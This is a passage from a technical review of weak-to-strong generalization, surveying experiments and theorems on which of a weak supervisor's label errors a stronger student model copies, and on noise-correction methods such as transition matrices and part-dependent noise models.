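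Even with a perfect, independent measure of difficulty, the supervisor's error rate on hard items doesn't show whether the student can tell which of them the supervisor gets wrong. Comparing existing supervisors doesn't settle this either, because supervisors whose errors cluster differently usually also differ in accuracy, size and training data. To isolate the effect of the error pattern, an experiment has to keep the number of wrong labels fixed and change which items receive them.

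## Experiments that fix the error rate and change the pattern of errors

Burns and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind, in which they made imitation easy. They had a doubt about their main results, because their large students were rather bad at imitating small supervisors, whereas a future model may be very good at imitating the people who supervise it.

### Errors that a student can reproduce

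Burns and colleagues ran one experiment on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They fed the questions to a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers. They then trained linear probes on these lists, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers. The supervisor probes could use only the first *k* numbers, while the student probes could use more. A student can reproduce its supervisor's answers exactly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 gold examples and labeled another 13,000 for the students.

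Burns and colleagues found that students trained on the supervisor's answers were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. On test questions, the students agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so they had copied many of its errors. The researchers then flipped gold labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisor. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

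Another experiment mixed the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the answers of a probe that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as the probe without the flips. It averaged out the flips but kept the probe's own mistakes.

PGR can be misleading in the mixed case. Suppose the 300-number probe is right 75% of the time and random flips change 20% of its labels. The labels are then right 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. If the ceiling is 85%, a student that reaches 75% accuracy has a PGR of 0.5, although it does no better than the probe.

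A formula from Li and Cai explains why copying was so complete. For a student that fits a linear function by least squares, with ample data,

student's squared error = its error with gold labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

A probe that uses only some of the numbers the student uses is a function the student can represent, so the student reproduces it without improving on it. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The groups differ only in whether their largest errors lie within what the student can represent.

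A class-level matrix describes random flips correctly, but a student with enough data averages those out anyway, and the matrix is wrong about the errors that remain.

### Six label sets with one error rate

SciQ probes are very simple students, so Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels on several of their language tasks. Within each task, every set had the same error rate as a real weak model. The ceiling model in the table is the strong model trained on gold labels.

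| Label set | Items that get the wrong label | What predicts the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | Those a small fine-tuned model gets wrong | The small model's weaknesses |
| Random | Any, by chance | Nothing |
| Longest prompt | Those with the most characters | Prompt length |
| Shortest prompt | Those with the fewest characters | Prompt length |
| Strong model unconfident | Those on which the ceiling model is least sure | The strong model's own doubts |
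| Strong model confident | Those the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | The strong model's own certainty |

PGR varied widely between the label sets, although all were equally accurate. On a real weak model's labels, students often improved for a while and then began to fit the weak model's errors. This overfitting came much faster when the longest prompts had the wrong labels. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training.

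Burns and colleagues found that an extra term in the training loss, the confidence loss, reduced the overfitting to a real weak model's errors. In its simplest form, according to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, it amounts to changing the label that the student trains on:

training label = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the weak label gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3, the student answers "harmful" and α is 0.5, the training label becomes 0.65, so the student is trained toward its own answer instead of the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

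A class-level matrix would miss the pattern of errors in the longest-prompt set. Suppose the error rate is 30% and prompt length is unrelated to the true class. The matrix then has 0.7 and 0.3 in each row, the same as for random flips. Because the two flip rates are equal, the correction changes no decisions for a flexible student. Such a student would do well on the random set without the correction, but on the longest-prompt set it would fit the labels best by reversing the answer whenever the prompt is long, and the correction does nothing to prevent this.

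Burns and colleagues did not try loss correction on these sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a correction would lose in practice. They also held only the overall error rate fixed. If long prompts are more common in one class, the longest-prompt set has a different matrix from the random one, and some of the difference in PGR could come from that. The comparison of human and synthetic labels on CIFAR-10, described earlier, did match the whole matrix, and the results of ordinary training still differed by 9 points.

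### The weak label inside the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak label to every prompt as an opinion, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" A student could match its training labels just by repeating the opinion.

Students copied the weak labels almost exactly. With ordinary training, the average PGR across tasks was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss it was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8, though the loss helped noticeably on several tasks. It probably failed on the others because it pulls the student toward its own current answer, which only reinforces the copying once the student has copied the weak label.

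Adding the weak label to the prompt makes every error predictable from the input, including errors that were random before. A transition matrix then returns the weak label unchanged, as it does for any student that can tell every item apart. Any other input feature that reveals the weak label would have the same effect.

### Repeats with other models

The basic weak-to-strong result holds up on open models. EleutherAI used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the student beat its supervisor on all 21 language tasks that left any room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 in two tests). Burns and colleagues had seen large gains from the confidence loss only when the student was far larger than the supervisor. Wen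 and colleagues, who got a PGR of at most 0.23 from earlier methods, used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student from the newer Qwen3 family.

Neither project repeated the tests with synthetic errors. The evidence from the six label sets and from the prompt test still depends on OpenAI's 2023 models.

A more recent experiment does fix the error rate, and it varies how the errors are spread among the wrong answers. The language tasks in Burns and colleagues' work have two classes, so a wrong label can only be the other class. With more classes, errors can either scatter or concentrate on one wrong answer. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) compares the two patterns on Laya, a text classifier with about 395 million parameters that chooses among named answers to a question about a message. A language model wrote and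 labeled Laya's 2,818 training examples.

Trained on clean labels, Laya answered 86.9% of 1,065 test questions correctly. Khan and Misri changed 548 training labels, about 20%. Spreading the wrong labels over all the other options lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead replaced each changed label with the option that models trained on clean labels most often confused with it. A much simpler classifier based on word and character counts lost 6.9 and 10.1 points on the same labels.

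Each noisy result for Laya comes from one training run. Khan and Misri also used the test questions to identify the confusable options, which may have made noise toward those options look more harmful than it is. They did not try sending the errors to one arbitrary option, so it isn't clear whether the damage came from concentrating the errors or from the similarity of the options.

Both patterns are class-level noise, which a transition matrix can describe. In both, about 80% of the labels for each answer are still right, so a flexible student with unlimited data would learn the correct answers. The extra loss therefore comes from limited training data, and a class-level correction might reduce it, though Khan and Misri did not test one.

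### Gold Loss Correction on a weak classifier's labels

Hendrycks and colleagues did test a class-level correction on labels from a weak model. They trained an image network on clean CIFAR labels for only ten epochs (passes through the data) and used its outputs to label the training images. Those labels were right 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100. They then trained new networks on these labels plus a varying share of gold ones. These are the test error rates:

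| Dataset and share of gold labels | Gold labels only | No correction | Forward correction, matrix estimated without gold | Distillation | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 62.9% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.6% | 27.1% | 26.6% | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 31.3% | 25.9% | 25.1% | 17.8% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 73.9% | 88.3% | 68.7% |
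| CIFAR-100, 10% | 67.3% | 66.0% | 68.2% | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 52.2% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 40.8% |

Gold Loss Correction beat training without correction in every row. On CIFAR-10, the gain was small with 500 gold images, but with 5,000 the correction removed about a quarter of the errors. The uncorrected networks also trained on the gold images, as ordinary examples, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain.

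Part of the gain came from treating the gold labels as correct during training. With 10% gold labels on CIFAR-10, this change alone lowered the error of forward correction from 25.1% to 22.9%, with the matrix still estimated without gold labels. The better matrix accounts for the remaining drop to 19.2%.

Distillation, which uses no matrix, did slightly better at the highest shares of gold labels. It trains a network on the gold images alone and mixes that network's predictions with the weak labels, so each image gets its own adjustment. With few gold labels, the network predicts poorly and the method fails.

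The labels in this test were much more random than a weak model's usual answers. Hendrycks and colleagues drew each image's label at random from the classifier's probabilities instead of using its top answer. They first flattened the probabilities with a temperature of 5, which means raising each one to the power of 1/5 and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the classifier gives one class a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly over the other nine, flattening lowers that class to 21% and raises each of the others to about 9%.

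The top answer is still the most likely label for every image, so a student that sees many similar images can recover it and average out the other labels. That is probably why the uncorrected network reached 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from labels of which 60% were wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from the same result that the weak labels had low bias. If they had used top answers, the labels would probably have been more accurate, but the remaining errors would have been ones that a student copies. The test is therefore good evidence that Gold Loss Correction handles heavy random noise from a model, but weak evidence about how it handles the systematic errors of a model that always gives its top answer.

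### Artificial noise that depends on the input

Oyen and colleagues created input-dependent errors directly. They drew points on a plane from ten overlapping clusters, one for each class, so they knew the exact class probabilities at every point. They then flipped a given share of the labels according to one of five rules, such as flipping labels near a class boundary or far from one, and trained a small neural network on the result.

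Flipping the labels of the points farthest from the boundaries did the most harm, significantly lowering accuracy even at 10% and 20% noise. The network tolerated class-level noise at much higher rates, up to about 50% when each class's errors all went to one wrong class. Wrong labels deep inside a class can create a new boundary there, while wrong labels near an existing boundary shift it slightly. The "strong model confident" set that Burns and colleagues used is similar because it puts the errors on the items where the strong model is most confident.

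Another of the five rules gave every point the same chance of a wrong label and let only the choice of wrong class depend on the point. Accuracy under this rule was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy under class-level noise. In this setup, the harm came from which points were mislabeled rather than which wrong class each one got.

The effect was much weaker on photographs. Oyen and colleagues used a hash, a short code that is similar for images that look alike, to decide which CIFAR-10 images to mislabel, and then trained networks with four methods designed for noisy labels. Averaged over the methods and settings, accuracy at 20% noise was 88.2% with input-dependent errors and 88.5% with class-level errors. At 40% noise, it was 77.3% and 78.3%. The effect therefore depends heavily on the rule for choosing which images to mislabel, and we can infer little about a typical case from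 the worst case on artificial data. Networks may also be unable to predict the hash-based errors, because the hash measures visual similarity and not meaning.

At 60% noise, which type of noise lowered accuracy more depended on how many wrong classes the errors went to. When each class's errors went to a single wrong class, one of the four methods, which filters out suspicious labels, reached 21.7% accuracy under class-level noise and 32.1% under input-dependent noise. With two wrong classes, the accuracies were 73.1% and 56.9%, respectively. When class-level noise gives 60% of a class the same wrong label, every image in that class is more likely to get that label than the true one, while input-dependent noise leaves some images more likely to be labeled correctly.

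Islam and colleagues used their method of degrading inputs to build a benchmark with 90 settings across CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and a table of census records, with error rates from 6% to 75%. Four or five different classifiers labeled each degraded item. For each item, they picked one classifier at random and used its answer as the training label.

They also proposed a measure of how far the noise departs from the class-level assumption. For each item, it takes the probabilities of the possible labels, subtracts the average probabilities for that item's class, and adds up the squared differences. The score is the average of these sums over all items and is zero if the noise is class-conditional. The supervisor described earlier, which mislabels 5% of easy items and 60% of hard ones, scores about 0.10. All 45 CIFAR-10 settings scored above zero.

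The score measures how much the flip rates vary between items, but not whether anything in the input predicts them, so a high score doesn't mean that a student can learn the errors. A labeler that always gives the same answer to the same item and is wrong on 16% of items scores 0.27, whether its errors follow a clear rule or fall on arbitrary items.

Islam and colleagues compared their labels with an older benchmark in which imperfect models label undamaged images. At low and medium noise rates, the two gave similar results. At high noise rates they differed, even though the students trained on undamaged images in every row below:

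| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Heterogeneity score | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect models, undamaged images | 47.8% | 0.152 | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Classifiers labeling low-contrast images | 47.3% | 0.140 | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Classifiers labeling images with Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 0.171 | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Ordinary training lost 3 to 4 points, while Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for noisy labels, lost 12 to 23. Both rely on a network fitting correct labels sooner than wrong ones, so they treat the examples with the highest loss as mislabeled. Islam and colleagues argue that wrong labels caused by degraded images are just as easy to fit as correct ones, so the methods keep the wrong labels and discard useful correct ones.

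Input dependence may not be the main cause. The heterogeneity scores of the three label sets are similar, and the low-contrast set, on which Co-Teaching did worst, has the lowest. The sets differ clearly in how much their errors concentrate on one class. Gaussian noise raised the share of images labeled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images were frogs. In the older benchmark, the largest such increase was 8 points. This concentration appears in a class-level matrix, so a class-level correction might handle some of it. Islam and colleagues did not include such a correction in their comparison.

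### What synthetic errors can stand for

Synthetic errors are useful for showing cause and effect. If two label sets for the same items have the same accuracy but the students trained on them differ greatly, the pattern of errors must be responsible. Synthetic errors are much less useful for predicting how much a particular student will copy from a particular weak model.

Most synthetic noise has a random component that the errors of a deterministic weak model lack. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), even instance-dependent noise is arguably the wrong description of such a model's errors. Drawing labels from flattened probabilities, or from a randomly chosen classifier, adds randomness that a student can average out.

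Islam and colleagues tested how realistic their label distributions were by comparing them with the answers of many human annotators on CIFAR-10 images. Their distributions were closer to the human answers than the older benchmark's were, and the ten closest settings were all mild degradations such as light fog or frost. This supports using mild degradation to imitate human uncertainty, but it is little evidence about the severe settings on which Co-Teaching failed, or about the errors of language models.

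Khan and Misri had a second language model label their test questions, and it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the same confusable option that their artificial noise used. Some matches may be due to chance, since several tasks had only two wrong options. Still, the matches suggest that errors concentrated on similar options are more realistic than scattered ones.

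Random flips are the easiest noise to produce, and students recover from them best. Burns and colleagues warn that they are very unlike the human errors that matter for supervising superhuman models. In their experiments, students copied a real weak model's errors more readily than random flips but less readily than errors that depend on prompt length. The students at first learned the task despite the weak model's errors, then later copied them. Human supervisors' errors might be easier to copy than a weak model's, since a language model has learned from much human writing and may predict people's mistakes better than a small model's.

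## Which of a weak model's errors the strong model inherits

The student probes on SciQ copied their supervisors' mistakes almost completely because they could compute anything the supervisors could. Most students cannot. A student may lack the features a mistake depends on, or the mistake may be hard to learn because similar inputs have correct labels. Theorists use both facts to explain why students beat their supervisors, dividing the supervisor's error into a part the student learns along with the task and a part it filters out.

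### Errors that the student cannot fit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as the solubility of a molecule. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. After training, the student's predictions still differ somewhat from the weak labels, and they call the average squared difference the misfit. Their theorem is

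student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2. A student that reproduces the weak labels exactly has zero misfit, so the theorem guarantees only that its error is no greater than the supervisor's.

The proof treats each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. Training moves the student to the point closest to the supervisor among all the points the student can reach. The theorem assumes that the truth is also within reach, and that blending any two reachable models gives another reachable model. The angle at the student's point between the line to the supervisor and the line to the truth must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor,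 but the student is already at the closest reachable point. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the squared distance from the supervisor to the student plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

Charikar and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on three sets of molecules, and the gain closely matched the misfit. They also used the theorem to choose among students trained on the labels of eight different weak models. The task was to predict a molecule's lipophilicity, or how readily it dissolves in fat. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was lowest, at 0.90, for the most accurate student, which had an error of 1.07. But every student's error was larger than its supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the simple inequality did not hold. A more general version of the theorem adds terms for limited data and for students that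 cannot fit the true function exactly.

Misfit alone does not show whether the student is right to disagree. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one supplied the labels, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theorem to classifiers trained with cross-entropy. Misfit is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The guarantee concerns the cross-entropy loss, which can fall without any rise in accuracy.

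### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

Li and Cai drop the assumption that the student can reach the truth. In their example with an average supervisor error of 5, predictions have two components and the student can adjust only one of them. The truth has something in both, so even gold labels leave the student with an error of 2, and whatever it inherits from the supervisor comes on top. Each case has two supervisors, with squared errors of 8 and 2:

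| Where the larger error lies | Supervisor's error | Part the student can represent | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the student's reach | 8 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| | 2 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Within the student's reach | 8 | 8 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| | 2 | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The students' average error is 3 in the upper case and 6 in the lower one. In the upper case, the supervisor with four times the error produces the better student.

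Unlabeled data is not enough to determine which case applies. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which every model makes the same predictions but the true labels differ. In one world, training on a certain supervisor's labels raises the squared error by 1 compared with using the supervisor directly, and in the other it lowers the error by 3. Without gold labels, any method for predicting whether training will help has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of these worlds.

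Gold labels can show whether training will help. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 were enough when all the supervisors had the same errors, but with 256 unrelated supervisors it took 749 to judge every case correctly. These numbers depend on the size of the gains in the simulation. Randomly chosen gold labels can also miss rare inputs. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing nothing from a slice that makes up 1% of the data.

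### Wrong labels among correct neighbors

A student can also correct an error that it is able to represent, if fitting the error would force it to make other errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves this for students that usually give the same answer to neighboring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a mislabeled message is a paraphrase of several correctly labeled ones, a student that gets those right will usually get the mislabeled one right too.

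The theorem needs a number *c* for how well the correct labels cover the wrong ones. Take the correctly labeled inputs of a class that the student answers correctly, as a share of all the correctly labeled inputs in that class. Their neighbors must include more than *c* times that share of the mislabeled inputs. If the student always gives neighbors the same answer, and the supervisor's error rate in the class is α, then

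student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the weak labels + α × (1 − 1.5*c*)

The bound also requires that α is below one half and that the student does not disagree with the weak labels too often.

The earlier example, in which the supervisor mislabels 160 of the 1,000 items in each class, shows why clusters are a problem. If the errors are scattered among similar items, *c* is close to 1. A student that answers every item correctly disagrees with 16% of the weak labels, and the bound on its error is 16% − 8% = 8%, although its actual error is zero.

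Now suppose 120 of the errors fall on the 200 hard items, and each item's neighbors are the items of the same class and difficulty. A student that gets every hard item wrong disagrees with only 12% of the weak labels, so training favors it over the student that is always right. It correctly answers 760 of the 840 correctly labeled items, or 90%, but these are all easy, so their neighbors include only 40 of the 160 mislabeled items. That makes *c* about 0.28 and raises the bound to about 21%, which is worse than the supervisor's 16%. The student's actual error is 20%. A cluster of errors breaks the condition because the neighbors of the mislabeled items are mostly mislabeled too.

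The paper measured *c* on movie reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a linear classifier that used the output of a pretrained text model. These are the results for the reviews that the rule labeled:

| True class | Estimated *c* | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
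|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

This fits the theory, but the rule was also wrong three times as often on positive reviews, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from *c*. The heuristic search used to estimate *c* may also miss the worst case.

The paper also explains why the choice of student matters. A classifier that just counts words can reproduce the rule exactly, including its errors, by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible."

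### Hard inputs and training for too long

Correct labels on easy inputs can also help a student with hard ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes artificial images made of patches. An image can contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. In a photo of a dog, for example, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. The hard signal for a class can be a pattern or its exact negative. A linear supervisor's scores for the two are opposite, so it can't learn the hard signal and is right only half the time on images that contain no other signal. It labels images with both signals correctly by using the easy one, and the student, a small nonlinear network, learns the hard signal from those images.

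In a simulation with 30% hard-only images, the supervisor reached 85.1% accuracy. The outcome for the student depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, it fit all of them and did about as well as the supervisor.
- With 2,000 labels, it fit all of them, including the wrong ones, and still beat the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it became almost perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with the wrong labels. Its accuracy then fell as training continued.

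The paper proves that, with abundant data, a student stopped at the right time predicts the true label even for the training images that the supervisor mislabeled. It observes the later decline but does not prove it. Its suggested explanation for the decline is that correctly labeled images soon have a low loss and barely affect training, so the mislabeled hard images dominate the later updates and undo some of what the student learned.

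This case is favorable because the supervisor's errors don't give the student a consistent wrong rule. The errors concentrate on hard-only images, but the supervisor's answers there depend on irrelevant noise and are wrong only half the time. If the supervisor got most hard-only images wrong in the same way, the correctly labeled mixed images would have to outweigh those errors.

The effect was small on modified photographs of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a pair of digits was even or odd, and some digits were almost too dark to see. The supervisors were about 86% accurate. Students gained 2.4 percentage points with 1,000 weak labels and 0.7 with 2,500, but lost 1.4 with 500. The standard deviation across runs was 1.2 to 4 points, so these gains are only weak evidence.

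### Supervisors that rely on the background

A spurious correlation is a correlation in the training data between a class and a feature that does not define the class. For example, if most photographs of landbirds show them on land, a classifier may learn to use the background and then fail on the minority group of birds in front of an unusual background.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, worked out the student's gain for a linear regression version of this problem. Let *g* be the minority group's share of the gold data that trained the supervisor, *u* its share of the student's weakly labeled data and *t* its share of the test data. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the gain is proportional to

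(*k* − 1) + D × [(*t* − *g*)² − (*u* − *g*)²]

where D measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features and *k*, which is at least 2, measures how complex those features are. The gain is always positive when *u* = *g* and shrinks as the two shares move apart. With *g* = 0.4, *u* = 0.1 and *t* = 0.5, the bracket is −0.08, so the student does worse than its supervisor whenever D is above 12.5 × (*k* − 1), even with unlimited weak labels.

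The student is not given the group feature that the supervisor uses, so it learns the supervisor's average behavior over the groups in its own data. A fitted model is most reliable near the average of its training data, so the supervisor's average behavior is most accurate when its training data and the student's have the same mix of groups.

This theory assumes that the supervisor errs only because it had few, noisy gold labels, so the theory does not cover a supervisor that would miss sarcastic threats no matter how many examples it saw.

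Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image benchmarks. They built students and supervisors from five pretrained image models, freezing each model and training only a classifier on top. In three benchmarks, the type of bird, object or pet is correlated with the background, and in the fourth, age is correlated with gender. The minority group makes up at most 5% of the images in the original training sets. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students beat it on all four benchmarks if their data were equally unbalanced, but the gain fell as their data became more balanced.

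Their remedy needs no group labels:

1. Train the student on the weak labels as usual.
2. Keep only the inputs on which the student is most confident.
3. Retrain it on the weak labels of those inputs with a loss that punishes confident disagreement less than cross-entropy does.

The loss is (1 − P^q) / q, where P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is between 0 and 1. If P is 0.01, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, while this loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4.

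Liu and colleagues compared this with ordinary weak-to-strong training in 70 combinations of models, benchmarks and data mixes, and average accuracy was higher with it in 67. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the benchmarks. Accuracy on the worst-off group rose by 21.1% on the bird benchmark and by 3.8% and 7.7% on the other two benchmarks that have such a group.

When the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data, selecting confident inputs mattered more than the choice of loss function. Using all inputs lowered performance by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while using cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. Selection removed a larger share of minority inputs than of majority inputs, which brought the student's data closer to the mix in the supervisor's training data. The gain therefore doesn't show that the student recognized the wrong labels. All three failures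 also occurred with supervisors trained on unbalanced data.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

A student may also become confident in wrong answers on inputs where its supervisor was close to guessing. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, using Llama language models and two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, which contain pairs of chatbot responses in which people had marked the better one.

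They give each model a score between 0 and 1 for each pair, based on how much more probability the model assigns to the better response than to the worse one. A score below 0.5 is an error. They measure the share of the student's errors on which the student scores below 0.25 while the supervisor scores between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this blind-spot deception, although it does not test whether a model is trying to deceive anyone.

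They compared four training pipelines. The supervisor and the student each learned either by imitating preferred responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) or by reinforcement learning (RL) from a reward model trained on preferences. People provided the preferences used to train the supervisor, and the supervisor provided those used to train the student.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Variance of the student's scores | Blind-spot share of errors |
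|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% |
| | SFT → RL | 0.016 | 1.9% |
| | RL → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| | RL → RL | 0.088 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| | SFT → RL | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| | RL → SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| | RL → RL | 0.050 | 7.3% |

The variance of the student's scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the blind-spot share, and 0.89 without the most extreme pipeline. Osooli and colleagues suggest using variance as an early-warning signal. Part of this correlation is built in, because the student's scores must spread out for any to fall below 0.25. A variance of 0.014 is a standard deviation of 0.12, which makes such scores rare regardless of the supervisor.

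Variance does not fully explain the blind-spot share. On HH-RLHF, the SFT → RL pipeline had lower variance than RL → RL but a larger blind-spot share. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's training affects where it is unsure. They treat all these results as exploratory because the experiments covered only eight settings.

The measure also does not separate inherited errors from new ones. A supervisor score of 0.45 means the student received a wrong label and a score of 0.55 means it received a right one, but the measure counts both as unsure. Comparing the student's confident errors with the labels it received would show how many it copied.

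Their upper bound on the student's error also differs from the one Charikar and colleagues proved:

student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

When the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, this bound allows a student error of up to 15.7, while the earlier theorem allows at most 2. The looser bound holds whatever the student can represent, so the student's disagreements with its supervisor may all be new mistakes.

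### How far linear models and small benchmarks carry over

The theorems about misfit and spurious correlations mostly describe students that train a final linear layer on frozen features. Developers often fine-tune the whole network, which can then represent almost any set of labels. Burns and colleagues saw gains when they fine-tuned large models this way, although the misfit theorem, taken literally, would predict zero misfit and no gain for such students. The gains must therefore depend on what a student learns early in training as well as what it could eventually represent. *From Linear to Nonlinear* describes this case better, since its student can fit the wrong labels but learns the right answers first. However, its images and networks are much simpler than real ones.

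Charikar and colleagues report that their result held at least qualitatively in small tests where blending two reachable models did not always give another reachable one. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data. In one set of artificial supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors show the same gap.

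The claim that equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students is better supported, because it also fits the results that Burns and colleagues got with six label sets on language models. The size of the effect is much less certain. Each image benchmark has one known shortcut, chosen by the experimenters, whereas a weak language model may have many unknown ones. Liu and colleagues did not test their remedy on language models. There, a student that has copied a supervisor's mistake may be confident about it, and selecting confident inputs would then keep the wrong labels.

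## Noise matrices built from parts of the input

Training only on confident inputs, as Liu and colleagues did, does not model the supervisor's errors. A separate noise matrix for every input would model them, but weak labels alone cannot determine that many matrices. As a compromise, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, estimated a handful of matrices and mixed them in different proportions for different inputs.

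Part-dependent noise models assume that the noise on an input depends only on its parts. People recognize objects from their parts, according to psychological and physiological research, so a misleading part can produce a wrong label. For example, someone might label a dog "cat" because it has pointed ears. This argument concerns human annotators, but it could also apply to a weak model that reacts to particular words or shapes.

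The matrix for input *x* is then a weighted average:

T(x) ≈ h₁(x) × P₁ + h₂(x) × P₂ + … + hᵣ(x) × Pᵣ

Here P₁ to Pᵣ are the transition matrices of the *r* parts, and the weight hⱼ(x) is the share of part *j* in the input. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the average is a valid transition matrix. With a single part, the formula reduces to the class-level matrix. With 20 parts and ten classes, the part matrices have 1,800 free entries regardless of the number of inputs, compared with 90 for the class-level matrix.

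### From weak labels to a matrix for each input

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the weak labels and record its internal representation of each input, which is a list of numbers.
2. Find *r* parts, each a list of the same length, and weights for each input, so that the weighted sum of the parts comes as close as possible to the input's own list. This is a variant of non-negative matrix factorization, a standard way to break data into additive components.
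3. Choose anchor points for each class. At an anchor point of class *i*, the network's estimated weak-label frequencies are row *i* of that input's matrix.
4. Fit the part matrices by least squares, so that mixing them with the weights from step 2 reproduces the rows found in step 3. Each class has *r* unknown rows, so it needs at least *r* anchor points.
5. Mix the part matrices for every input, using that input's weights.
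6. Train the classifier with a corrected loss in which each input has its own matrix.

Step 4 has a unique answer only because it reuses the weights from step 2. If step 4 also had to estimate the weights, many combinations of weights and part matrices would fit equally well. Xia and colleagues therefore assume that each part contributes to the labeling errors in the same proportion as it contributes to the representation.

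For step 6 they tried forward correction and importance reweighting, which multiplies the ordinary loss on each item by

model's probability for the class that the weak label names / predicted probability of that weak label

They also tested versions with a slack variable, a single table of small adjustments learned during training and added to every input's matrix. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* introduced the slack variable to repair class-level matrices estimated from poor anchor points.

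### Two parts and two classes

Suppose the messages in a filter are mixtures of plain wording and joking tone. One harmful anchor message is 80% plain and 20% joking, and the supervisor labels messages like it "harmful" 78% of the time. Another is half and half, and gets that label 60% of the time. Let *a* be the chance that the supervisor catches a harmful message made only of plain wording, and *b* the chance for one made only of joking tone:

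0.8a + 0.2b = 0.78

0.5a + 0.5b = 0.60

The solution is *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3. If two safe anchor messages with the same weights get the label "harmful" 9% and 15% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.05 and 0.25. The part matrices then supply a matrix for a new message that is 10% plain and 90% joking:

| True class | Label "harmful": plain wording | Label "harmful": joking tone | Label "harmful": new message |
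|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Safe | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Suppose the supervisor labels messages like the new one "harmful" 34% of the time. The two-class inversion gives (0.34 − 0.23) / (0.36 − 0.23), or about 0.85, so the message is probably harmful. Using the matrix of the 80% plain message would have given (0.34 − 0.09) / (0.78 − 0.09), or about 0.36, and led to the wrong conclusion that the message is probably not harmful.

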